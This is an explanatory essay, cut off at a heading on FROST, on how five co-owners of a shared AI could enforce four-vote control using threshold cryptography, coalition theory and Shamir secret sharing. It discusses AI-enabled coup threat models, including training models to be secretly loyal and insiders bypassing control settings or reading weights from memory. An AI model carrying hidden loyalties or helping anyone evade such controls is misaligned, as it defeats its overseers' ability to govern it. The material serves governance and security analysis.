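# Enforcing Supermajority Control of a Shared AI with Threshold Cryptography and Multi-Party Approval

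## What a shared AI consists of and who might seize it

Threshold cryptography is a set of techniques for dividing a secret key among several holders, so that a fixed number of them must cooperate before anyone can use it. Multi-party approval applies the same idea to people and software, so that one person's request has no effect until others agree to it. Both appear in proposals for AI systems that several states or companies would own together, and whose owners want some decisions to require more than a bare majority. Such a rule is easy to write into a treaty or charter but much harder to enforce when one of the owners wants to break it.

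Suppose five parties, A, B, C, D and E, pay for one AI and own it jointly. Each is a principal, meaning a party with a recognised say over the AI, such as a state, a company or a member of a board. Each principal has one vote. Ordinary decisions, such as those on budgets and hiring, need three votes. Important decisions need four, a number called the quota. A hosts the machines on its own premises and employs the technicians who run them.

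Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) makes a fairly detailed proposal for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the eight other founding states 15% between them. The remaining 33% would go to countries that agree to stop training their own frontier models and to later investors, including companies. Votes would be proportional to equity. A simple majority would decide most matters, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought, a research organisation, modelled the project on Intelsat, the international satellite body, and describes the note as work in progress. Forethought's companion piece, *Intelsat as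 a Model for International AGI Governance*, leaves voting shares and enforcement to future work.

### What there is to control

The model weights are the numbers that training produces, stored in files. Anyone with a usable copy and enough computing power can run the model. An owner who copies the files leaves the originals in place, so the other owners may never notice. Outsiders want the weights too. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, a developer may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing them.

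A training run is the long computation that sets those numbers. Somebody has to choose the data, the behaviour to reward and when to stop. Shorter runs, known as fine-tuning, then adjust the finished model. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that any fine-tuning process could produce a model that acts against its original specification, and that technical staff constantly fine-tune models for research. Principals who guard only the main run therefore remain vulnerable to tampering through fine-tuning.

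Whoever allocates the chips that run the model decides who uses the AI, for what, and in how many copies. Davidson and his co-authors estimate that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies, if each were as efficient as a human brain. A principal who secretly diverts a tenth of the machines therefore gains a very large workforce without stealing any files.

The last component is the model's instructions and safeguards: the document that describes its intended behaviour (the "model spec"), the standing prompt that an operator places before every conversation, the filters against dangerous requests, and the usage logs. Changing these can take little effort and have an immediate effect. In an AXRP podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson alleged that Elon Musk was altering the prompts of the chatbot Grok to promote political views he likes. Whether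 or not that is true, a prompt is text that one person with the right login can edit.

The charter has to specify which of these acts need four votes. In the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the examples of major decisions include the choice of developer, constraints on the model spec, deployment, the release of weights and amendments to the treaty, but not starting a training run.

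### Encryption, keys and signatures

Encryption scrambles a file so that it is unreadable without a key, a random number that a computer can use to restore the original exactly. If the weights are encrypted, the parties can guard a short key instead of an enormous file, and five parties can split that key among them. Forethought proposes this for its international project, "if technically feasible", with two-thirds of the founders having to agree before anyone can decrypt the weights. Encryption doesn't protect the weights while the model runs, because an ordinary chip has to decrypt them before it can compute with them, which leaves them readable in the machine's memory.

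A digital signature is evidence that the signer consented to a message; it does not hide the message. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that she keeps secret and a public key that she gives to everyone. Her computer calculates the signature from the private key and the message. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the matching private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the message since. The message might read "deploy version 7 with safeguards file 12, until 1 March". It can also contain a fingerprint of the weights, a short number computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file, so that four signatures approve only that exact model. A key holder is the person or body who keeps a signing key, or one share of a split key, on a principal's behalf.

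Counting signatures is straightforward for software. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes an experiment with three principals, Alice, Bob and Carol, and seven scenarios of 1,000 governance events each. An event passed when it had enough valid signatures. Other scenarios covered too few signatures, a forged signature from Bob, and an attempt to count Alice twice, which a check for duplicate signers caught. The result is welcome but narrow, because an attacker who can replace the counting program doesn't need to forge signatures.

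### Promises, settings and locks

Say the charter requires four votes before anyone may release the weights. That sentence can bind the five principals with very different strength.

The weakest form of shared control is a promise, such as a treaty, shareholder agreement or company policy. These promises work because courts, markets or other states punish a breach afterwards. Such punishment is less effective than usual for a shared AI. A court can order A to pay damages for copying the weights, but the copy will still exist, and if the AI is powerful enough, A may no longer need to obey the court.

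A software setting can enforce the same rule. A storage system keeps the file locked until four named people click "approve", and an ordinary engineer cannot bypass this check. But the system's administrator can shorten the list of approvers, lower the required number of approvals from four to one, or restore a backup onto a machine that lacks the check.

A lock is a rule that no group smaller than the quota can break, even if the group includes administrators. If the weights are stored only in encrypted form, and the key exists only as five shares of which any four suffice, an attacker gains nothing by pressuring the administrator, because she does not have the key.

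A rough way to tell these apart is to identify the smallest group of people who could take the forbidden action immediately. Under a promise, that may be one engineer with access to the file. Under a setting, it is the administrator or her boss. Under a lock, it has to include people acting for four different principals. Plenty of arrangements that look like locks would fail this test because of a minor detail, such as an old backup.

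### Who might seize it

One adversary is an insider with privileged access, such as a system administrator, an engineer on the training team, or the project director. Davidson and colleagues regard insiders as the most significant threat, especially senior executives, who may already hold the permissions they need or be able to demand them. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, a newsletter essay from October 2026, argues that AI systems will not run themselves for the foreseeable future, so a ruler who replaces his officials with machines still depends on a small technical staff. This dependence gives the five principals some protection, because the director cannot do everything alone, but it also leaves them exposed to the staff she depends on, whose logins give access to everything.

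The second adversary is a bare majority of three. A, B and C cannot lawfully release the weights, but they can lawfully appoint the administrator, because hiring and firing are ordinary business. If only a setting enforces the four-vote rule, they can appoint an administrator who will change the setting. In Forethought's design, the United States is a bare majority by itself, because its 52% of the votes lets it decide most matters alone. Making the choice of developer a major decision closes one route of this kind.

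As the host, A controls the doors, the power supply, the network and the chips, and if A is a state it also controls the police. It can read the machines' memory, turn away the other principals' inspectors, or keep the AI running after a vote to stop. The host is also unlikely to be the weakest member. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%.

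Forethought proposes putting half of the project's computing power in the United States. It would split the key to the weights because the United States might take over the data centres after creating AGI. It would also add kill switches that the leaders of every founding member could use. In a footnote, Forethought doubts that the United States would accept this and offers a milder version, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and may destroy its own.

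These adversaries need not be different people. A is the host, may be one of the three, and pays the insiders' salaries.

### Why exclusive access is dangerous

Seizing a state has so far required many helpers, who can refuse, leak or strike. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson et al., April 2025) describes how AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence could remove that check. Leaders might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone might train systems to be secretly loyal and to pass that loyalty on to their successors. Or a few people might gain exclusive access to capabilities that nobody else can match.

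Exclusive access matters most for a shared AI because such access is dangerous even where no army or ministry has adopted AI. If many actors had comparable systems, they could keep one another in check. A group with sole access could look for weaknesses in military networks, design weapons without staff who might reveal the work, or plan better than its opponents in courts and elections. The report notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening, so the group would not need to overpower a whole army.

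The authors expect access to narrow in two ways. Rising costs, faster AI-driven research and government centralisation would reduce the number of leading projects. Inside each project, restrictions on dangerous capabilities would bind employees while the leader claimed an exemption, and automation would remove the researchers who now need access to do their jobs. The evidence since then is mixed. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) observed in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another, so no company had a runaway lead. But Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for public release. A forum post, *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, argues without measurements that such a model shrinks the group needed to cause targeted disruption.

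Pooling five principals' efforts in one AI makes it more valuable to seize. The report warns that a single centralised project leaves no peer able to audit it and makes the state dependent on one supplier. Davidson was less categorical in the AXRP interview. He thought a very carefully designed central project could lower the risk, because AI companies currently face so few constraints, but that several regulated projects would probably lower it further. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, a figure he called "very made up".

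The report's safeguards are numerous. Most of them are promises or settings.

| Safeguard | What it depends on | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in model specs and contracts: obey the law, refuse to help plant secret loyalties | The developer trains the model to follow them | Whoever can retrain the model |
| Audits for secret loyalties | The developer opens its models, data and code to auditors | The developer, by withholding access |
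| Security that holds against executives: separate duties, several code reviewers, strict access controls | Staff follow procedure and administrators leave the controls alone | An administrator, or her superior |
| Disclosure of capabilities and usage, with protection for whistleblowers | Leaders report honestly, or someone talks | The project's leaders |
| Independent boards, mutual vetoes, oversight by legislatures and courts | Each body uses its powers and the others obey | An actor strong enough to ignore the rest |
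| Access for auditors, legislators and many employees | The operator keeps serving them | Whoever runs the machines |

Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these on the way to seizing power. They make an exception for technically enforced terms of service and government oversight, which nobody can remove unilaterally. It is true that a government cannot rewrite its supplier's terms and a company cannot dismiss its overseers. But the supplier can rewrite the terms and the state can dismiss the overseers, so together they can remove both safeguards. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) ranks this alliance, between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company, among the two most likely routes to rule by a tiny group. It estimates an overall chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up in control of the future, assuming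 that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes that involve only company leaders make up about 8%. These are largely gut estimates, as their author admits.

Safeguards that depend on compliance still have some value. Many people who would take power if it were within reach will not dismantle a working system to get it, and dismantling one takes time and loses allies. But the five principals want stronger safeguards for their four-vote decisions, and the report only touches on these, for instance where it suggests requiring several people's permission for access to models without safeguards.

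### What a binding scheme needs

For the four-vote rule to work as a lock, five conditions have to hold together.

1. No usable copy of the weights exists outside the lock. One readable backup, or one engineer's fine-tuned version on a test machine, gives its holder the AI without any vote.

2. Every important decision passes a check that counts to four. Guarding the weights alone leaves training, deployment and the prompt to whoever has the login. Training is the hardest of these to cover: *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, still lists as an open research question how rules recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in common, could govern a training run.

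3. The key holders are independent of one another. A duplicate check of the kind in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* notices one key used twice. It cannot notice that two keys answer to the same employer, or that one contractor stores four of them in the same building.

4. No losing coalition, meaning any group of principals too small to carry the decision, controls the hardware. Otherwise A can wait until the other principals have lawfully unlocked the model, then read the weights out of memory or delete the program that asks for signatures.

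5. The principals can recover from loss. With a quota of four out of five, the loss of two shares locks everyone out for good, whether the cause is a fire, a death or a principal that ceases to exist. The recovery procedure must itself need four principals, because a spare key in the director's safe would hand the AI to the director.

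## Turning a voting rule into a list of coalitions that can act

To enforce their four-vote rule with a split key, the five principals first have to restate it as a list of every group of principals who may act. Five principals can form 32 groups, counting the empty one. Under the three-vote rule, 16 of these can carry a decision: ten groups of three, five groups of four and the full five. Under the four-vote rule, only six can. Game theorists call the groups on the list winning coalitions and the rest losing coalitions.

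### One object in two fields

Hameed and Slinko (2013), in *A Characterization of Ideal Weighted Secret Sharing Schemes*, use a definition of voting rules that goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern (1944). A "simple game" is a set of players and a non-empty family of winning coalitions. The family must be monotonic, meaning that adding players to a winning coalition never makes it lose.

Cryptographers arrived at the same object by studying how to share secrets. In 1987 Ito, Saito and Nishizeki described a way to divide a secret so that any "qualified" group of trustees could recover it and no other group could. They called the list of qualified groups an access structure, and they also wanted a qualified group to stay qualified when members were added. Benaloh and Leichter (1990), in *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions*, found it hard to imagine a meaningful way of sharing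 a secret without that property. If A, B, C and D can open a lock, they can still open it when E joins, because they can ignore E's share. An access structure is therefore a simple game, and theorems about voting, such as those in Taylor and Zwicker's 1999 book on simple games, apply directly to split keys.

Some voting rules can't be turned into a list of coalitions that can act. Many assemblies, for example, require two thirds of the votes cast. If A and B vote yes, C votes no and the others are absent, the motion passes, but if D and E also attend and vote no, it fails. Whether A and B can act depends on how many others vote no, so a fixed list can't include them as a coalition. A split key can't register a "no" because members can only supply or withhold their shares. The charter must therefore state its quota as a fraction of all votes, including those of absent members.

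The list can be short. *Simple Games* (2026), lecture slides from the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya, notes that the minimal winning coalitions, those that lose if any member leaves, are enough to describe a rule. The four-vote rule has five of them, one for each group of four. The slides also define a "proper" rule as one under which two groups with no members in common can never both win. Any rule with a quota above half is proper. Under the four-vote rule, any two winning coalitions also share at least three members, so the lock can't receive contradictory orders unless three principals back both.

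A higher threshold also makes obstruction easier. A blocking coalition is a set of principals without which the others cannot act, and in a k-of-n scheme any n−k+1 principals form one. Blocking takes three principals under the three-vote rule but only two under the four-vote rule.

### Which rules are cheap to encode

A scheme encodes a voting rule efficiently if each key holder has little secret material to guard. Cryptographers call a scheme perfect if a losing coalition learns nothing about the key, and ideal if each share is also no longer than the key. Plain k-of-n rules are efficient to encode because each party holds only one number, according to lecture slides from Bar-Ilan University.

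Votes of unequal weight are the next simplest case. Shamir, one of the two inventors of threshold schemes, considered a company whose president can open a secret alone, while a vice-president needs one executive's help and executives on their own need a group of three. *Generalized Secret Sharing using Permutation Ordered Binary System* (2014) recounts this example. It needs only an ordinary split with a quota of three, in which each executive gets one share, each vice-president two and the president three. In *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (1990), Simmons objected that the most senior people then have the most secrets to protect. He worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which helps to build American nuclear weapons, and doubted that people could handle several shares each securely if the ranks differed widely.

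Benaloh and Leichter avoid the bundles where they can by nesting one split inside another. They write the rule as a formula of ANDs, ORs and thresholds and pass the key down through it. An AND splits the key into random parts that add up to it and sends one part down each branch. An OR sends the same number down every branch. A threshold uses an ordinary k-of-n split to produce the parts. Each principal gets one number for every appearance of her name in the formula.

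A United Nations Security Council resolution, for example, needs all five permanent members and at least four of the ten others. Hameed and Slinko express this rule with weights, giving each permanent member seven votes and each of the others one, with a quota of 39. Under Shamir's method, each permanent member would then hold seven numbers. With nesting, the key is split into six parts, all of them required. Each permanent member holds one part, and the ten others share the sixth under a 4-of-10 split, so everybody holds a single number. Hameed and Slinko observe that every rule with veto players can be split this way, into a requirement that all the veto players agree and a smaller rule for everyone else.

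Nesting can also encode rules that no system of weights can. Simmons imagined a treaty under which two members of a Russian control team and two members of an American team must agree before anyone can take a certain action. Suppose each team has three members. Russians 1 and 2 with Americans 1 and 2 form one winning group, and Russians 1 and 3 with Americans 1 and 3 form another. If the first group trades American 2 for the second group's Russian 3, both groups lose, because one now has only one American and the other only one Russian. If votes had weights, the trade would leave the combined weight of the two groups unchanged, so they couldn't both drop below the quota. This is an instance of the trading test that Hameed and Slinko take from Elgot and from Taylor and Zwicker. A nested scheme can easily implement the treaty by making the key the sum of two parts and giving each team one part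 under a 2-of-3 split.

A weighted rule therefore does not always allow an ideal scheme, in which each principal's share is no longer than the key. Beimel, Tassa and Weinreb partly worked out in 2008 which weighted rules do, and Hameed and Slinko completed the classification. Such a rule is always a chain of k-of-n rules, each nested in the one before, with at most one block of a few special types near the end. Outside this family, some principal may have to guard a share longer than the key. Benaloh and Leichter prove that this happens with four trustees when the key can be recovered by A with B, B with C, or C with D.

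Rules without a compact formula need the most key material. Ito, Saito and Nishizeki's method, later published in a journal as *Multiple assignment scheme for sharing secret* (1993), works for any list of coalitions. In a simple version for the four-vote rule, the key is the sum of ten random pieces, one for each pair of principals, and both members of a pair get its piece. Any four principals together hold all ten pieces, but any three lack the piece given to the absent pair. Each principal has to guard four numbers instead of one, which is manageable. But a rule of 34 out of 50 has nearly ten trillion minimal blocking coalitions, and the method needs a piece for each, whereas an ordinary threshold split needs only 50 shares.

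Benaloh and Leichter's counting argument implies that most rules have no short formula, so their method cannot encode them efficiently. The Bar-Ilan slides describe how efficiently general rules can be encoded as a "big open problem". This hardly matters for a shared AI with a handful of owners. Five owners have only 32 coalitions to list, and negotiators write rules that people can state in a sentence, which usually have short formulas.

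### The "Intelsat for AGI" rule

Forethought's proposed international project, "Intelsat for AGI", is a good test because it has several voting rules and a split key. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make China more likely to take part, but could join later. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over a few decisions while the United States runs the project day to day.

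The countries other than the United States have at most 48% of the votes, so the United States has a veto over everything. All nine founders together have 67%, barely above the two thirds that a major decision needs. Assuming the eight smaller founders split their 15% equally, each has just under 2%, so if one of them dissents, the other founders need votes from outside the group. The additional requirement that two thirds of the founders agree means that six of the nine must agree, so any four can block.

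That additional requirement matters more than it seems to. Forethought would let companies buy equity but not vote, and it doesn't say whether their equity counts in the total used to calculate a two-thirds majority. If it does not count, the American share of the votes rises as companies invest. Companies and other later investors can buy 23 of the 100 points of equity. Once 22 points carry no vote, the United States has 52 of the remaining 78 votes, which is exactly two thirds. It could then meet the votes test alone, and only the founders test would prevent it from acting alone. But the draft treaty in the appendix omits the founders test and requires only two thirds of the votes, including for amendments to the treaty itself.

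The list of coalitions that could decrypt the weights is different again. Decryption would require two thirds of the founders to agree, and Forethought suggests splitting the key with Shamir's scheme or something similar. This would enforce a rule that the charter doesn't contain. Six founders could decrypt the weights without the United States, even though they have about 11% of the votes and could not carry a decision to release them. The United States and five allies could also decrypt them with about 61%, still short of two thirds of the votes.

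The differences are easier to see in a simplified example, with numbers that are not from the proposal. A has 52 votes, B, C, D and E have 12 each, and all five are founders.

| Decision and rule | Smallest winning coalitions | Smallest blocking coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision: simple majority of votes | A alone | A alone |
| Major decision, draft treaty: two thirds of votes | A and any two others | A; any three of the others |
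| Major decision, main proposal: two thirds of votes and of founders | A and any three others | A; any two of the others |
| Decrypting the weights: two thirds of founders | Any four of the five | Any two of the five |

The rule in the main proposal becomes "A and three of the other four". The only difference from the plain four-of-five rule is that B, C, D and E can no longer act without A. Two nested splits can encode this rule. The key is the sum of two parts, with A holding one and the other four holding the second under a 3-of-4 split. A weighted split with six shares, a quota of five and two shares for A would also work. It is slightly weaker against theft, because B, C, D and E would need to steal only one of A's two shares, whereas they would need A's whole part in the nested version.

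The full proposal needs two splits as well. One part of the key would be split according to votes and the other among the founders under a 6-of-9 rule, so that only a coalition that passes both tests could rebuild the key. The split by votes is clumsy because dividing the 15% equally in whole numbers would take 800 key shares, with 416 for the United States and 15 for each smaller founder. Since Forethought would sell equity in stages, somebody would also have to deal new key shares and retire the old ones after each sale.

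The treaty text omits most of this machinery, including the split key and the kill switches. It places the half of the machines outside the United States in "a Founding Member country or countries", which would let one ally host that entire half. Forethought has become less confident since it first wrote the note. It now thinks it more likely that AI would speed up software research only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve the problem of making AI systems behave as intended.

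### Why one key cannot serve two quotas

Ordinary and major decisions need different lists of coalitions, and a single key can encode only one list. In the toy version, A alone may decide to restart the machines after a power cut, but releasing the weights takes A and three others. Both acts need the weights in readable form. If A alone can rebuild the key, A can restart the machines but can also take the weights. If rebuilding the key takes four principals, A needs three others after every power cut. A rebuilt key gives the same access whatever the reason for rebuilding it. A second key for the same file does not help, because whoever can rebuild the easier key can read the weights.

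Simmons described a "prepositioned" scheme that lets the same shares control several actions, but with the same k-of-n quota for each. The holders receive their shares in advance but cannot recover anything, even all together, until someone sends them one more piece of information. Different activating pieces make the same shares yield different secrets. He had military orders in mind, where a higher command might want to enable one of several actions. For the five principals, one activating piece could unlock a new model and another could unlock the power to replace its safeguards, without new shares. Whoever keeps the activating pieces could also veto every action by withholding them.

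The principals therefore need a separate lock for each power, and the things they lock must be technically separate. Signatures are more flexible here than decryption keys, because a signed message can specify the action it authorises. A checking program can require A's signature for "restart" and four signatures for "release". The difficulty is then classifying each action correctly. A project director who wants to avoid a vote can describe a new round of fine-tuning as maintenance, and the program will require only one signature.

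The original Intelsat faced the same problem. According to Forethought's history, the interim agreements of 1964 gave the United States 60.1% of the votes and listed fourteen important decisions that needed another 12.5%. For some of these, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5% between them, so the European members could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. An access structure does not change with time, so to reproduce the 60-day clause, the principals would have to trust a person or a clock to release an additional share on the right day. Whoever controls the clock could shorten the wait. In 1973 the definitive agreements capped the American share at 40%, which would have required new splits throughout.

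Most decisions in the early Intelsat were unanimous in practice, so its members seldom tested these rules. If the owners of a shared AI distrust each other, they might test such rules every week.

### What a higher quota achieves

A quota of four makes a seizure harder to organise than a quota of three, but whether it also removes the reason to attempt one depends on what each group could gain. Let the total value of the AI be 1, and v the value a coalition could secure by acting alone. *Stability in Coalitional Games* (Endriss, 2025) defines the core as the set of divisions in which every coalition receives at least its v. If a coalition receives less, all its members could do better by breaking away, so the division is unstable.

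Assume that a winning coalition can take the full value of 1 and a losing one gets nothing. If the five members divide that value equally, any three of them hold 0.6 and any four hold 0.8, so a winning coalition under either the three-vote or the four-vote rule would gain by taking everything. Any division, equal or not, gives a positive amount to some member, say E. The other four then have less than 1 between them and can gain by excluding E, so the core is empty under both rules. Endriss proves more generally that a simple game has a non-empty core only if at least one player has a veto. Here nobody has a veto unless the rule requires all five votes, in which case every member has one.

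A veto makes the core non-empty, but the stable divisions leave nothing for parties without one. In a game from Ohio State University lecture notes, player 1 needs either of two partners, and the only stable division gives player 1 everything. The rule "A and three of the other four" puts A in the same position. Any one of the others is replaceable, so A can keep looking for partners who will accept less. In an example from *The Core*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, four parties divide $100 million. The core is empty under the original majority rule. An 80% requirement makes two parties indispensable, and every stable division then shares the whole sum between those two. The higher quota produces stable divisions there because it creates vetoes. Among five principals with equal votes, an 80% requirement is the four-vote rule, which gives no one a veto.

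Any two of B, C, D and E can block, so two of them can counter A by binding themselves to vote together. The pair then amounts to one player with a veto, and the core contains every division between A and the pair. European governments similarly negotiated as a bloc over Intelsat to increase their bargaining power.

So far we have assumed that a coalition either takes everything or gets nothing. A real attempt might fail, or might destroy part of the value it was meant to capture. Suppose instead that any s of the n principals can secure a fraction v(s) of the value. The core is then non-empty exactly when v(s) is at most s/n for every s.

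If the condition holds, equal shares are stable, since every group of s principals receives s/n. For the other direction, take any stable division among five principals. Each of the ten trios must receive at least v(3), so the trios' totals add up to at least 10 × v(3). Each principal belongs to six trios, so the same sum equals 6 times the whole value of 1, or 6. Hence v(3) is at most 0.6. There are five foursomes and each principal belongs to four, so by the same argument v(4) is at most 0.8. These are special cases of the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, which Endriss states for games of every kind.

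Suppose v(3) is the chance that three principals can bypass the lock, and that they lose their shares if they fail. Suppose also that they are risk-neutral, so a 60% chance of the whole AI is worth as much to them as a guaranteed 60% share. If only a software setting protects the weights, a trio that appoints the administrator might have a 90% chance, which makes the attempt worthwhile. If a proper lock cuts the chance to 30%, they do better by keeping their lawful 60%, so the lock can be stable against trios without being unbreakable.

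The break-even chance of 0.6 depends on the assumptions. Cautious principals would want better odds. If sole control of the AI is worth one and a half times as much to the trio as the AI is worth to all five, a 40% chance is enough. If the conspirators keep their shares after a failed attempt, any chance above zero makes the attempt worthwhile. Treaties and courts are therefore still useful alongside a cryptographic lock, provided they can penalize failed attempts heavily.

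Coalitions of four are harder to deal with because they don't need to bypass anything. The rules allow four principals to rebuild the key, and if they use it to cut out the fifth, v(4) is close to 1, well above 0.8. Better protection of the key cannot change this, so bringing v(4) down to 0.8 or below requires something else that destroys at least a fifth of the value when one principal is pushed out.

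Forethought's kill switches might do that. If any one founder could disable all the data centres, and the switch worked, no group that left out a founder could count on keeping anything, although each founder could then also threaten the rest. In a milder variant, each founder can destroy only its own chips. Suppose that each of the five principals owns a fifth of the chips and that the AI's value is proportional to the number of chips running it. A breakaway group of s principals then keeps s/5 of the value, exactly what its members would receive under equal shares, so equal shares are only just stable. If four fifths of the chips yield 90% of the value, the core is empty again.

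The same reasoning shows a weakness in the full proposal. Suppose that each founder can destroy the chips on its own soil, and that the eight smaller founders host the half that is outside the United States. Together they hold 15% of the equity, and six of them are enough to decrypt the weights. If they broke away and the United States destroyed its own machines, they would still have half the computing power and a working model. On this crude measure, that is worth 0.5, compared with the 0.15 they receive by staying. If the key's access structure required the United States, as the toy rule requires A, they would have no lawful route to the weights without it.

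## Splitting a key and signing by quorum

Once the five principals have agreed that any four of them may act, they need a key that any four can use but no three can. Shamir's method, from *How to Share a Secret* (1979), does this by giving each person a single number. Padlocks could also do it in principle, but the paper begins with a textbook puzzle that shows how many locks and keys this can take. If eleven scientists want a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can, the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

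### Shamir's polynomial

Two points fix a straight line, three fix a parabola, and four fix a cubic, a curve of the form a + bx + cx² + dx³. For a quota of four, the person who sets up the scheme, called the dealer, sets a to the secret and picks b, c and d at random. The secret is then the curve's height at x = 0. The dealer gives each key holder the height at a different point, and any four of them can work out the curve and recover the secret.

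All the arithmetic is modulo a prime number, which means dividing each result by the prime and keeping only the remainder. Real schemes use primes with dozens of digits. For an example small enough to check by hand, take the prime 97, the secret 42 and the curve

f(x) = 42 + 13x + 7x² + 5x³.

At x = 1 the height is 67, which is A's share. At x = 2 it is 136, which leaves a remainder of 39, so B gets 39. C, D and E get 85, 41 and 34 in the same way. (Each principal has one key holder here, so the letters can stand for either.)

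To recover the secret, A, B, C and D multiply their shares by fixed numbers and add the results. For the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 these multipliers are always 4, −6, 4 and −1:

4·67 − 6·39 + 4·85 − 41 = 333 = 3·97 + 42.

Other groups of four use different multipliers. For A, B, C and E, the multipliers are 28, −5, 51 and 24, and the sum is 6,832, which also leaves a remainder of 42.

Suppose A, B and C try to do this without a fourth share. Their three terms add up to 374, so if the secret is s, D's share must be 374 − s modulo 97. If the secret is 0, D holds 83, and if it is 1, D holds 82. Each of the 97 candidates fits exactly one possible fourth share. Because the dealer chose the coefficients at random, all 97 are equally likely, so A, B and C know no more about the secret than someone with no shares. A faster computer would not help them, because Shamir's scheme, unlike most cryptography,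 does not depend on some calculation taking too long.

Shamir described schemes with n = 2k − 1 as very robust, where n is the number of shares and k is the quota needed to recover the key. For five key holders, that means a quota of three. The holders can still recover the key if two shares are destroyed, and a thief who learns two of the remaining three cannot. With a quota of four, a thief needs one more share, but the key is lost if two shares are destroyed.

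### Doing without a dealer

The dealer knows the secret, so if A's technicians run the dealing program, the quota protects the key from everyone except A. A dishonest or careless dealer could also hand out shares that don't lie on one cubic, and the principals might not find out until they needed the file.

Verifiable secret sharing lets key holders check their shares when they receive them. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) describes a version by Feldman in which the dealer disguises the coefficients and publishes the results. To disguise a coefficient, the dealer raises a fixed number to the power of that coefficient, modulo a second prime. This is easy to do but impractically slow to undo when the numbers are large. In the toy example, the second prime can be 389 and the fixed number 16, whose powers repeat every 97 steps. The dealer publishes 16⁴² = 25,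 16¹³ = 150, 16⁷ = 171 and 16⁵ = 221, all modulo 389.

A raises 16 to the power of her share, 67, and gets 49. She multiplies the four published numbers and also gets 49. The results match because multiplying powers adds their exponents, and 42 + 13 + 7 + 5 = 67. B's point is x = 2, so he checks that 25 · 150² · 171⁴ · 221⁸ equals 16³⁹, and both come to 36. If all five checks succeed, the shares lie on one cubic.

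The published numbers also let the group catch a key holder who lies later. Suppose D reports 40 instead of 41 when the group recovers the secret. The sum is then 334, so A, B and C get 43, which is the wrong key. D knows about the error and corrects for it, so she alone learns the real key. The others can check D's share against Feldman's numbers, see at once that it is false, and ask E for his.

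Feldman's scheme leaks some information, because anyone who could undo the disguise, for example with a large quantum computer, could recover 42 from 25. Pedersen's variant adds random masking, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power can learn nothing about the secret from the published numbers.

The dealer knows the key in both variants. Distributed key generation prevents this by making all five principals dealers. Each picks a random number, hides it in a random cubic, and sends each of the other four a point on that cubic. Each then adds the four points she received to the point she kept from her own cubic. Adding cubics gives another cubic, so the five totals are shares of a new secret, the sum of the five random numbers. Nobody has calculated that sum, and three conspirators cannot, because they have only three points on each of the other two principals' cubics. Feldman's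 check works on each of the five cubics separately.

The principals should therefore create a new key in this way instead of splitting one that somebody already has. If A encrypted the weights last year with its own key, splitting that key now would still leave A with a full copy of it.

### Using a key without rebuilding it

Shamir imagined a company whose signing machine reads the magnetic cards of any three executives, rebuilds the signing key, signs a cheque and destroys the key. The machine briefly holds the whole key, so anyone who had tampered with it beforehand could keep a copy, although Shamir thought it needed no protection against inspection because it stores no secrets. The principals' machine would probably stand on A's premises, where A might be able to tamper with it.

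Threshold cryptography avoids that moment by having the key holders compute with their shares directly. According to NIST's *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography* project page, the key does not have to be reconstructed even during the computation. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets cryptographic standards for the US government.)

The toy numbers show how this works for decryption. The published number 25, which is 16⁴², can serve as a public key, so anyone can encrypt to the group. Suppose the weights are in a file locked with an ordinary file key, and that key is the number 100. A computer protects the file key in three steps, all modulo 389:

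1. It picks a random number, say 3, and stores 16³ = 206 as a hint.
2. It raises the public key to the same power, which gives a mask of 25³ = 65.
3. It multiplies the file key by the mask, stores the result, 276, and forgets the 3.

Removing the mask requires computing 206⁴², but nobody has the 42. Each key holder raises the hint, 206, to the power of her own share. A gets 206⁶⁷ = 171, and B, C and D get 365, 157 and 327. Anyone can combine these results using the earlier multipliers as exponents: 171⁴ · 157⁴ ÷ (365⁶ · 327) = 65. Dividing 276 by 65 recovers the file key, 100.

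With threshold decryption, the long-term key, 42, never appears on any machine, and the key holders can reuse their shares for the next file. But the file key does appear on the machine that performs the last division, so whoever controls that machine can read the weights.

A threshold signature is a single, ordinary-looking signature that at least k key holders must work together to produce. The key is split in the same way, but the output is not a secret, so an eavesdropper who copies it learns only that the group approved a message.

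### FROST in two rounds

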